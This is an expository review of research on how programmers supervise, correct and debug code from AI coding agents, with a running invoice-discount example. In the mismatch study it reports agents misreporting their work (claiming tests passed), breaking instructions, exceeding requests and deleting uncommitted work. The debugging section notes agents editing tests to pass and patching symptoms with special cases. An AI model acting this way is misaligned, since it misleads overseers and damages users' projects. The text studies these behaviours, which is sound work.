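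| What the programmer had just done | Participants | Offers taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | Students | 73% |
| Written a comment | Students | 69% |
| Run the program | Students | 67% |
| Committed a change | Professionals | 52% of 155 |
| Sent an unclear prompt | Professionals | 46% of 35 |
| Declined an edit by the assistant | Professionals | 31% of 39 |

The students' figures measure help they used, while the professionals' measure offers they opened, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Among the professionals, the first and last moments differ clearly. Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one said the offers felt "like advertisement". After a commit, developers had finished a piece of work and were ready to look back at it.

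Developers who opened an unrequested suggestion didn't necessarily trust it, and only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable. They took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy code from these suggestions, compared with 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to better timing. But the unrequested suggestions were all about code quality, whereas developers could bring any problem to the chat, so the chats may have taken longer because the problems were harder.

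### Supervising a running agent

A programmer using a coding agent also has to decide how closely to watch it and when to step in. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, each working for about 40 minutes on their own task with their usual agent. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise it. The researchers used the diagrams to adapt engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework for people supervising autopilots and industrial robots.

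The result has seven stages. The examples here come from the wholesaler's plan to give each customer a separate discount.

| Stage | What the programmer might do | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Write down the goal, limits and checks, and revise them | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Read the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Review, or a new plan |
| Wait | Do something else while the agent runs | Monitor or review |
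| Review | Check that last year's invoices still reprint unchanged | Teach, manual fix, or the next task |
| Teach | Tell the agent which case it missed | Monitor or wait |
| Manual fix | Correct a label by hand | Review |
| Update assets | Add a lesson to the context file | The next plan |

In Sheridan's framework, the supervisor plans and then translates the plan into commands. The developers mostly skipped the second step because the agent could work directly from their plan. They also treated waiting as a separate stage, and many moved back and forth between watching and waiting. One developer would read for a bit, do something else, then come back and stop the agent if something seemed "really off".

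How they stepped in depended on the problem. When monitoring showed that the whole approach was wrong, they stopped the agent and made a new plan. For smaller problems, they sometimes sent an extra prompt without stopping it. Once the agent had finished, they usually asked it to correct its own mistakes, but they made the correction themselves if it was simple or if they expected further prompting to take longer.

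Park and colleagues also read 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. Some developers put more effort into planning so they could spend less time monitoring, and a few described agents running for days without interruption. The researchers chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so these developers probably think about it more than most. The framework describes how people supervise agents but doesn't test which way works best.

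Starting another task while waiting for an agent can disrupt a programmer's work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. A programmer who leaves one agent to check another has to remember both tasks.

### How often programmers correct agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had chosen to install a tool that records their sessions and links them to the resulting commits. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

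Programmers in the Claude Code sessions usually waited for the agent to stop before stepping in. They interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they sent a message after it had stopped to correct it, reject its work or report that something had failed.

A language model that rated the sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50, so the frequent pushback does not seem to mean that the agents mostly failed. Many corrections are probably part of the gradual refinement that developers also use in chat.

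Baumann and colleagues also had a language model sort sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" kept the same goal but corrected the agent in detail, "vague requesters" left decisions to it, and "mind changers" gave it a new goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, including in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code.

Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit. Programmers left another 29.8% uncommitted, and later edits by the agent or the programmer replaced most of the rest. Some of the discarded code was still useful, since a throwaway script can help find a bug.

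In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, though their logs don't record whether anyone read the code. People pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, so they were at least checking what the program did. More of the agent's code survived than in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code (65.0% versus 55.9%), which could reflect better code or less careful checking.

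Sessions where the person and the AI both wrote code also took less logged time, at a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines compared with 10.7 for vibe coding. The logs leave out time that people spent coding before or after the session, which probably makes the shared sessions look faster than they were, because people wrote some of those lines themselves.

### What the corrections were about

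*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for mismatches between what programmers wanted and what agents did. A language model found 16,118 mismatches, and human checkers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The sessions include 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies share some of their evidence.

| What the agent did | Share of mismatches | Example |
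|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0% | Added infinite scrolling when the programmer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that tests had passed when they hadn't |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a build failure in one file |
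| Did more than the programmer asked | 10.2% | Treated a question as permission to edit |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

A mismatch can appear in more than one row. Some of these problems are easier to catch while the agent is working. For example, an unwanted migration shows up early in the agent's edits. A false claim about tests usually comes at the end, and watching the agent helps catch it only if the programmer checks what the tests did.

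Only 9.3% of mismatches had a visible resolution in the conversation. Of those, 91.5% were resolved after the programmer pushed back, 5.5% when the programmer took over, and 3.0% when the agent corrected itself. Many of the other mismatches may have been resolved too, since people often move on without saying that a fix worked. The figure for self-correction is probably too low because Tang and colleagues counted only mismatches that the programmer complained about, which leaves out mistakes the agent fixed before anyone objected.

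The only harm from about 90% of the mismatches was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work. Damage in terminal sessions more often extended beyond the code, for example to a live website. Terminal agents often carry out broader tasks, so a programmer who stops watching one may risk more damage.

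Mismatches became less frequent per turn between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving faulty code fell, while the share involving violated instructions or misreported work rose.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

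The two trends fit together because approving and interrupting are different ways to control the agent. Suppose an agent starts to edit order entry when it should only write `discount_for`. A new user sees a request to edit the file and refuses. An experienced user who has turned off these requests has no chance to refuse, so they stop the agent when they see the edit appear. If automatic approval simply meant that people had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

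Anthropic takes the figures as a sign that experienced users actively monitor their agents. This is plausible, but the figures are averages and don't show that the same people do both. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months may also have worked differently from the start. People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing mistakes. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

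Automatic approval is no longer purely a sign of experience, because some users now have it by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes this change, which applies to several plans and removes most permission requests. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most may have been harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people were approving them without reading.

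### Checking code but not actions

In a survey of 203 agent users by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

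Reviewing the code doesn't reveal everything an agent has done. If the agent tests the discount rule on the wholesaler's live database, it may change real orders, but the diff will show only the new rule. The diff also won't show whether the agent read a password or sent data to another service.

Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one.

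Respondents counted toward the 61% if they were lax about just one type of action, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable, so the figure doesn't mean that most careful reviewers were reckless. Among all respondents, 36% often approved internet access or the use of connected tools without close review, and 21% often did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

Respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were less cautious. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

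People who inspected diffs were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and recommend showing what an action will change before asking for approval.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that comes to a gap in its instructions can ask or guess. A question interrupts the programmer, and a wrong guess creates rework. If *q* is the chance of guessing wrong, *r* the time to put it right and *i* the time a question costs, asking saves time on average when:

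```
q × r > i
```

With invented numbers, three gaps in the wholesaler's instructions might look like this:

| Decision left open | Chance of a wrong guess | Time to put it right | Expected rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the discount line is bold | 50% | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| Whether the threshold applies before or after tax | 20% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Whether reprints of old invoices may change | 20% | 3 hours | 36 minutes |

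If the programmer is watching the agent and can answer in a minute, the last two questions are worth asking. If the programmer is busy with another task and loses 12 minutes to the interruption, only the question about reprints is worth asking. A 12-minute loss seems realistic. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work.

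The agent's questions usually take the least effort to answer before it starts, when the programmer is still thinking about the task and can answer several at once. If a gap appears only later, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or make a guess that is easy to undo and report it at the end. A guess that nobody notices can do far more harm than the table shows, since the wholesaler may send out wrong invoices for weeks.

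Developers' preferences roughly follow this reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. The figure for ambiguous instructions was 66% among people who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, compared with 40% among the others.

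Studies differ on how often coding agents ask questions in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. It stops more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The two studies covered different users and dates, and may have counted different things. The most common reason Anthropic lists for Claude stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. Neither study measured whether the questions came at the right moments.

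Better questions would prevent only some mismatches. Tang and colleagues traced 15.4% of them to unclear or incomplete instructions, where a question might have helped. In 36.5%, the agent didn't follow a clear instruction.

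## Checking and debugging code the programmer did not write

When an agent guesses wrong and nobody notices, the mistake may first appear months later, for example as a wrong figure on an invoice, and someone then has to debug code that no person wrote.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure, which is the wrong behaviour somebody sees, from a fault, which is the defect in the program that causes it. People often call both a bug. A fix is valid if the program runs and the observed failure has gone, but it is correct only if it removes the fault. Much of the difficulty with generated code comes from fixes that are valid but not correct.

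### Working out what the code was meant to do

Programmers who wrote the code usually remember why most of the lines are there, which parts they were unsure about and what they changed last, so they can check the most likely cause of a bug first. Someone who prompted for the code knows what they asked for but not why the assistant chose a particular condition or data format. They have to work out what each part is for before they can tell whether it is wrong.

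The mistake may also come from the prompt or from missing context. Code can follow the prompt exactly and still be wrong because the prompt left out a requirement, or it can rest on a false assumption about the rest of the program because the agent never read a relevant file. If the programmer corrects only the code and not the prompt or context file, the agent may make the same mistake in the next feature.

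Programmers have always debugged their colleagues' code, but they could ask the colleague about it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an eye tracker to watch 28 people, mostly students, repair faulty Java code from GitHub Copilot. Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments that had served as prompts, probably to find where the two didn't match. When a block contained many errors, some people deleted it and wrote their own. Some faults were unlike those a person would make. In one program, Copilot had written the answers to the task's examples directly into the code, and a participant thought the numbers 1, 2 and 3 had some special meaning.

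Unfamiliar code can also have an advantage. One participant said they would "fall into the same traps" when debugging their own code, whereas Copilot approached the problem from a different angle.

Tang and colleagues told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, and reported a higher workload. In the other group, 11 of the 14 people didn't realise the code came from an AI. The difference in bugs fixed is only just significant (p = 0.04), but it suggests that people find more bugs when they expect AI mistakes. Someone reviewing a colleague's pull request may not know whether AI wrote the code.

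### One bug, three routes

Suppose an agent has added customer discounts to the wholesaler's program, and nobody wrote the script that compares reprinted invoices with the originals. In March, a customer orders goods for €480 before tax, which is below the €500 threshold, so there is no discount. In June, the sales staff lower that customer's threshold to €400. In September, the customer's accountant asks for a copy of the March invoice, and the copy shows a total of €432.

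The fault is in a line that should use the discount saved with the order and work out a new one only if none exists:

```
discount = order.saved_discount or discount_for(order.customer, subtotal)
```

In Python, `or` uses the second value when the first is missing or zero. The program saved a discount of 0 in March, so this line ignores it, applies the new threshold and takes off 10%. Orders that did get a discount reprint correctly, so the feature appears to work.

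A programmer who diagnoses the bug by hand reprints the invoice and then looks at the values in the calculation, either by printing them or with a debugger, a tool that pauses the program at a chosen line. The saved discount is 0 and the final one is 4,800 cents, which leads to the faulty line. The repair checks whether the saved value is missing, which Python writes as `None`:

```
discount = order.saved_discount
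if discount is None:
    discount = discount_for(order.customer, subtotal)
```

Looking for the bug in recent code edits doesn't help here, because the June change was to a customer's threshold, not the code. The programmer may also misread a saved discount of 0. If the program saves 0 for every new order until it calculates the real discount, this repair removes the discount from all new orders. Whoever wrote the code would probably remember whether it does this, but anyone else has to check the code that creates orders.

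The programmer could instead send the problem back to the assistant. There is no error message to paste, so they describe the symptom, as many developers did in *Programming by Chat*: the March invoice shows €432 and should show €480. A good agent may trace this to the faulty line. But it can also deal with the complaint by adding a condition:

```
if order.date < date(2026, 6, 1):
    discount = 0
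```

The March invoice is now right, but an April order for €600 loses its original 10% discount. The programmer reports this too, and the agent limits the new condition to orders of up to €500. Both invoices are then correct, but the faulty line is still in the code. In October the staff lower another customer's threshold to €400, and the invoice for that customer's July order of €450 reprints with a discount it did not originally have.

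| Version of the program | March order | April order | July order, reprinted after October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | €480 | €540 | €450 |
| As the agent wrote it | €432 | €540 | €405 |
| After the first complaint | €480 | €600 | €405 |
| After the second complaint | €480 | €540 | €405 |
| With the faulty line repaired | €480 | €540 | €450 |

After the second complaint, the program has more code than before and gives the right answer for every invoice anyone has asked about, so the programmer has no reason to keep looking.

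The third option is to ask for a test that reproduces the failure, and to tell the agent to leave the program alone until that test exists:

```
def test_reprint_ignores_new_threshold():
    order = saved_order(subtotal=48000, saved_discount=0)
    set_threshold(order.customer, 40000)
    assert order_total(order) == 48000
```

The last line requires a total of 48,000 cents. With the faulty program, the test fails and reports 43,200, the same as on the reprint, so the test has reproduced the bug. The agent then changes the program until the test passes. The test stays in the project and will fail again if the bug returns.

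The programmer has to read the failure message, because a test can fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a missing customer record. A wrong fix can also pass a single test. If the agent dates the test order in March, the date condition in its fix will make the test pass. A second test with an order dated yesterday would expose the wrong fix, and a third, which checks that a new order still gets its discount, would catch the misreading of 0. The programmer should also check the diff for changes to the tests, because an agent can make a test pass by editing it.

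### An experiment with verified fixes

Most studies of debugging use tests to judge whether a fix works, so a fix like the condition on the date could count as a success. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues avoided this by using a prover, a program that tries to show mathematically that code meets its written specification for every permitted input. They gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to repair nine programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write such specifications next to the code. One program modelled a 24-hour clock but accepted 24 as an hour. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in a chat window. Ten people took part in the AI group and 15 in the other.

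The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Novices did better with AI, while people with at least five years of programming experience did somewhat better without it. Nobody in the AI group solved the hardest task.

In the recordings, several participants got into what the researchers call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggests a plausible fix, the prover rejects it, and the programmer tries another version without understanding why the last one failed. In one session the model's answer included the right fix among several irrelevant ones, but the participant gave up before reaching it. Less experienced programmers sent 25 prompts on average, compared with 4.9 for experienced ones. The most successful participants gave the model the code and the prover's output, judged each suggestion before using it, and adapted it themselves.

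This is weak evidence about debugging with current agents. The sample was small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and all four people who signed up but didn't take part came from the AI group. GPT-4o mini was a small model, and it made mistakes with Eiffel's syntax. Participants also had to pass messages between the prover and the chat, whereas a coding agent could run the prover itself and keep working until a fix passed.

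The loop probably matters more in ordinary programming than in this experiment, where the prover rejected every wrong fix. The wholesaler's programmer has only a few invoices to check, so each wrong fix seems to work. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues didn't measure whether repeated prompting made the programs longer, but it would not be surprising if it did, since Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' programs accumulated nearly identical branches as the agents extended them.

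### How people check generated code

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) draws on 527 written accounts collected from scientists and other researchers in the summer of 2025. Each person described one recent programming task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT, and the median respondent had been programming for six years. The table covers the 506 accounts that were clear enough to analyse.

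| How they judged the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the data or text it produced | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of their subject | 11.1% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

These figures are probably too low, because people don't mention everything they do. Anyone who looked at a plot must have run the code, but O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks people described. They also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests. 28.7% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program, so most of those people didn't mention tests when they described checking AI code. Many of the tasks involved plotting or one-off data preparation,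 where writing a test may not seem worthwhile.

Running the code is a particularly weak check in research, where nobody may know the right answer in advance. A program that merges two tables incorrectly can still produce a tidy table. People's confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

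Experience somewhat affects what people do when the code fails. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (median rating) | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
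| I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The groups differed significantly on only the first two statements, and both differences were fairly small. On a separate question about how often people checked the code before using it, about 45% of professionals said they always did, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. These answers fit poorly with the last row of the table, where all three groups claimed to check carefully. Perhaps people who can't read the code have a lower standard for what counts as checking carefully.

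All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and agreed that it could look right but behave wrongly. Fawzy and colleagues suggest that people know about the risks but differ in how well they can act on that knowledge. The groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers accounted for how long people had used the tools and how much they coded, with and without AI. People who spent more hours coding without AI reprompted less and checked more often. The data are self-reported, and professionals may feel more pressure to say that they check.

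Programmers can also ask an agent to check its own work, and some people may do this instead of testing. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced web developers in March 2026 as they used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines for organising golf tournaments. The developers had up to two and a quarter hours and sent 380 prompts in total. The researchers supplied 136 automated tests, which participants could run but not read, then grouped participants by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain their work.

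| Group | People | Tests passed, on average | Prompts asking the agent to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 104.5 | about 17% |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 | 112 | 29.5% |
| Close Steerer | 1 | 31 | 6.5% |
| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 43.5 | 20.0% |

The Hands-off Delegator and the Detail Specifiers asked for checks most often and spent the least time running tests themselves. Qiao and colleagues say these patterns describe only their sample. Two of the groups contain only one person each, and the 17% figure, calculated from the paper's reported averages, is close to the Detail Specifiers' 20%.

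The Hands-off Delegator also passed more tests than the average for any other group, so leaving the checking to the agent doesn't seem to have harmed the result. But the researchers wrote the tests, and the agent's work had to meet that independent standard before the participant could move on. New features at work rarely come with a complete set of tests written by someone else.

### Making the program's behaviour easier to judge

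People often find it easier to judge an example than a block of code. TiCoder, a system developed at Microsoft Research and two universities, uses this to find out what a programmer wants. It has a language model write several versions of a function and some tests, runs every test on every version, and looks for tests that some versions pass and others fail. It then shows the programmer one of these tests and asks whether the test is right. If the programmer says yes, TiCoder discards the versions that fail the test, and if the programmer says no, it discards those that pass.

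TiCoder chooses the test that divides the versions most evenly. If *a* versions pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is:

```
score = min(a, b) / max(a, b)
```

If three of six versions pass a test and three fail, the test scores 1, and either answer removes three versions. If five pass and one fails, the test scores 0.2 and may remove only one. For the wholesaler, a useful question would be whether a €480 order that had no discount should still cost €480 on a reprint after the threshold drops. Answering "yes" removes any version with the faulty `or`.

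Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried this with 15 people, mostly PhD students, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). In each task, participants saw up to five versions of a short function from GPT-3.5 and judged which, if any, was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, when they first answered yes or no to two tests. With TiCoder, they also reported less mental effort and weren't significantly slower.

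A variant that asked people to fill in the expected result themselves did less well, at 64%, which was not significantly better than working without tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this is serious because TiCoder then throws away the correct version.

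The trial probably shows TiCoder at its best, because Fakhoury and colleagues picked tests that would each remove one or two of the faulty versions, and all the functions were short. In an earlier evaluation, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test TiCoder offered matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. A wrong test can still help, but only if the programmer notices the error and rejects the test. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues for extending this kind of clarification to coding agents, and cites the same trial of 15 people. It is unknown whether people can judge examples as easily when a test involves a database and several screens.

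Another technique shows the values inside a running program next to each line and updates them as the programmer edits. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested it with 17 people, mostly students, in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. Eight saw these live values, and the other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted. In one task they chose among five AI suggestions for finding the most common pair of letters in a text. Ties were supposed to go to the pair that came first in the alphabet, but none of the suggestions handled them correctly.

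Three people without live values accepted a faulty suggestion in that task. One of them relied on a code comment, according to which the code settled ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with live values found the problem with ties by noticing that two pairs had the same count. In a second task, time ran out on three attempts without live values before the participant had judged the suggestions. Nobody with live values failed in either way, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

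Live values would also have helped the wholesaler's programmer, who could have seen a saved discount of 0 next to a new one of 4,800 cents. But they cover only the order on the screen, so somebody would still have had to choose the March order. Ferdowsi and colleagues found that live values did little to help people who had located a fault but didn't know how to repair it.

### Tests by the same agent

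The wholesaler's agent had written tests for customer discounts, and they all passed, but they didn't use the real database. In a test, programmers often replace a database or an outside service with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. Mocks keep tests fast and repeatable, and let programmers try out a payment without charging anyone. But a test that uses a mock shows only that the code works with the mock. The agent had assumed that an order without a discount has no saved value, so its mock database returned `None` for such orders, while the real database returns 0.

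The tests shared the code's mistake, as can also happen with the meaning of "over €500", so passing them was weak evidence that the code was correct. A test is stronger when its expected result comes from an independent source, such as a saved invoice or an amount the owner has worked out.

Agents use mocks a little more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects that contained configuration files for coding agents. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

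Part of that gap comes from differences between projects, since some programs need more mocks than others. When Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same project, they found a small difference in projects where agents were very active (a median of 36% against 28%) and a negligible one where agents were less active. They counted a commit as an agent's only if it named the agent as an author, so the other commits may contain AI-written code, which could hide some of the difference.

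Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They didn't check whether each mock was sensible or whether the tests missed any bugs, so the results don't show whether agents use too many mocks, which is the question in the paper's title. They recommend putting rules about mocking in the context file. The wholesaler's file, for example, could require tests of saved orders to run against a copy of the real database.

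## How well programmers understand code they prompted for

A programmer who knew that the wholesaler's database stores 0 for an order without a discount could have seen that the agent's mock should not have returned `None`. Programmers learn many facts like this while writing code by hand, but may never come across them if they prompt for the code instead. Several experiments have measured how much less people who prompt know about the resulting code.

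### The theory in programmers' heads

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur argued that programmers build a theory of the program as well as its code and documents. By a theory he meant a working knowledge of how the program's parts relate to the activity it serves. Someone who has this theory can explain what each part is for, justify its design, and see how to fit in a change. Naur thought nobody could fully recover the theory from the code and documents alone, so a program would be hard to maintain once its original team had left.

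The wholesaler's program saves the discount with every order because a customer's accountant compares reprints with the originals. Anyone can see from the code that it does this, but the reason is part of the theory.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to work with AI. Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

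Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. The definition in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) also covers individuals. It is the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it to work on it. Not understanding a script that you will run once and delete doesn't count as cognitive debt under this definition.

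The same paper reviews 76 blog posts and similar sources by practitioners. The practitioners report that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while code works and passes its tests, and that it makes the code harder to maintain and debug. These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because people who have run into it are more likely to write about it.

### Testing the programmer as well as the program

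Programmers who use AI can make a correct change to a program without understanding the surrounding code, so a correct change gives teachers and employers weaker evidence of understanding than it used to. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application. One student passed all 13 tests with GitHub Copilot's help, mostly by pasting in its first answer, but got only 5 of 15 points on questions about the code. Another passed nine tests but got no points for predicting what would happen if someone removed part of the code. In their later study of the golf-tournament program, Qiao and colleagues also found that people's test results did not always match how well they explained the code.

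Researchers therefore need a separate measure of understanding, and each of the common ones has a weakness.

| Method | Example from the wholesaler's program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | What does the database store for an order without a discount? | May reward memory for details |
| Explanation | Why does the program save the discount with each order? | Favours people who explain things well |
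| Planted errors | Change `>` to `>=` and see whether the programmer notices | Covers only the kinds of error the researchers chose |
| Extension | Add a discount for early payment without an agent's help | Depends on the quality of the existing code too |

### Self-written, generated and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used planted errors to compare code that people wrote themselves with code they prompted for. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each got three small Java tasks, one of which was an invoice calculator with different rules for different customers. They solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

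Participants had to revise each solution until it passed the researchers' tests. They didn't know that the experimenter would then check how well they understood the code. The experimenter planted four errors in each solution, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one, and five in a prepared solution to the task participants had only read about. Participants looked for the errors without AI or other help.

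| | Self-written | Generated in a chat | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for task, order and skill | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People took about 20% less time with code they had written than with code they had prompted for, and they found about 11% more of the errors (8.5 percentage points). The difference in time per error is barely significant (p = 0.043). The gap between code they had prompted for and code they had never seen is much larger and clearer, so people had learned a good deal from prompting for the code and getting it to work, though probably less than from writing it.

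Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. Memory also helps in real debugging, but participants took this test in the same session in which they wrote the code, so the advantage might be smaller a few weeks later.

Participants in this experiment took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a solution by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant. Using the assistant saved them about ten minutes, and they then spent only 30 seconds more looking for errors. But they also missed more errors, and an error that reaches a customer can take hours to sort out. Each task required only one method (a function that belongs to a class), so the experiment can't show how the extra checking time and missed errors grow in a program with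 hundreds of methods.

The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a modest model that the researchers hosted themselves with its reasoning mode turned off. When they tried it ten times on one of the tasks, a grade calculator, its first answer was wrong every time. Participants may have learned from having to correct it. With a stronger model, people might understand less because the first answer works, or more because the code is closer to what they expected.

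### What agent users know about their own websites

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited their files and the others a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines. Both ran on GPT-4.1. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of AI help, and students with the chatbot still had to write most of the code themselves.

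The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Afterwards, students answered questions that a language model had written about their own code:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

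Agent users did little better at picking out their own snippet than the 50% expected from guessing. People can be expected to recognise code they typed, and they can understand a program without remembering its wording. The result for questions about the code's purpose is more worrying, because students could see the code while they answered.

The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code worked. If the second explanation is right, agent users could describe a fault but might struggle to find it in the code.

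Everyone then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent users knew less about their code but started from better code, and they did about as well as the others. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the better starting code raised agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered those scores by about 20. These estimates rest partly on correlations between students, so they don't prove that weaker comprehension lowered scores.

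The results also show that an agent can hide differences in skill. Among students who used an agent, those who had done badly on a web programming quiz built websites as accurate as everyone else's but understood them less well.

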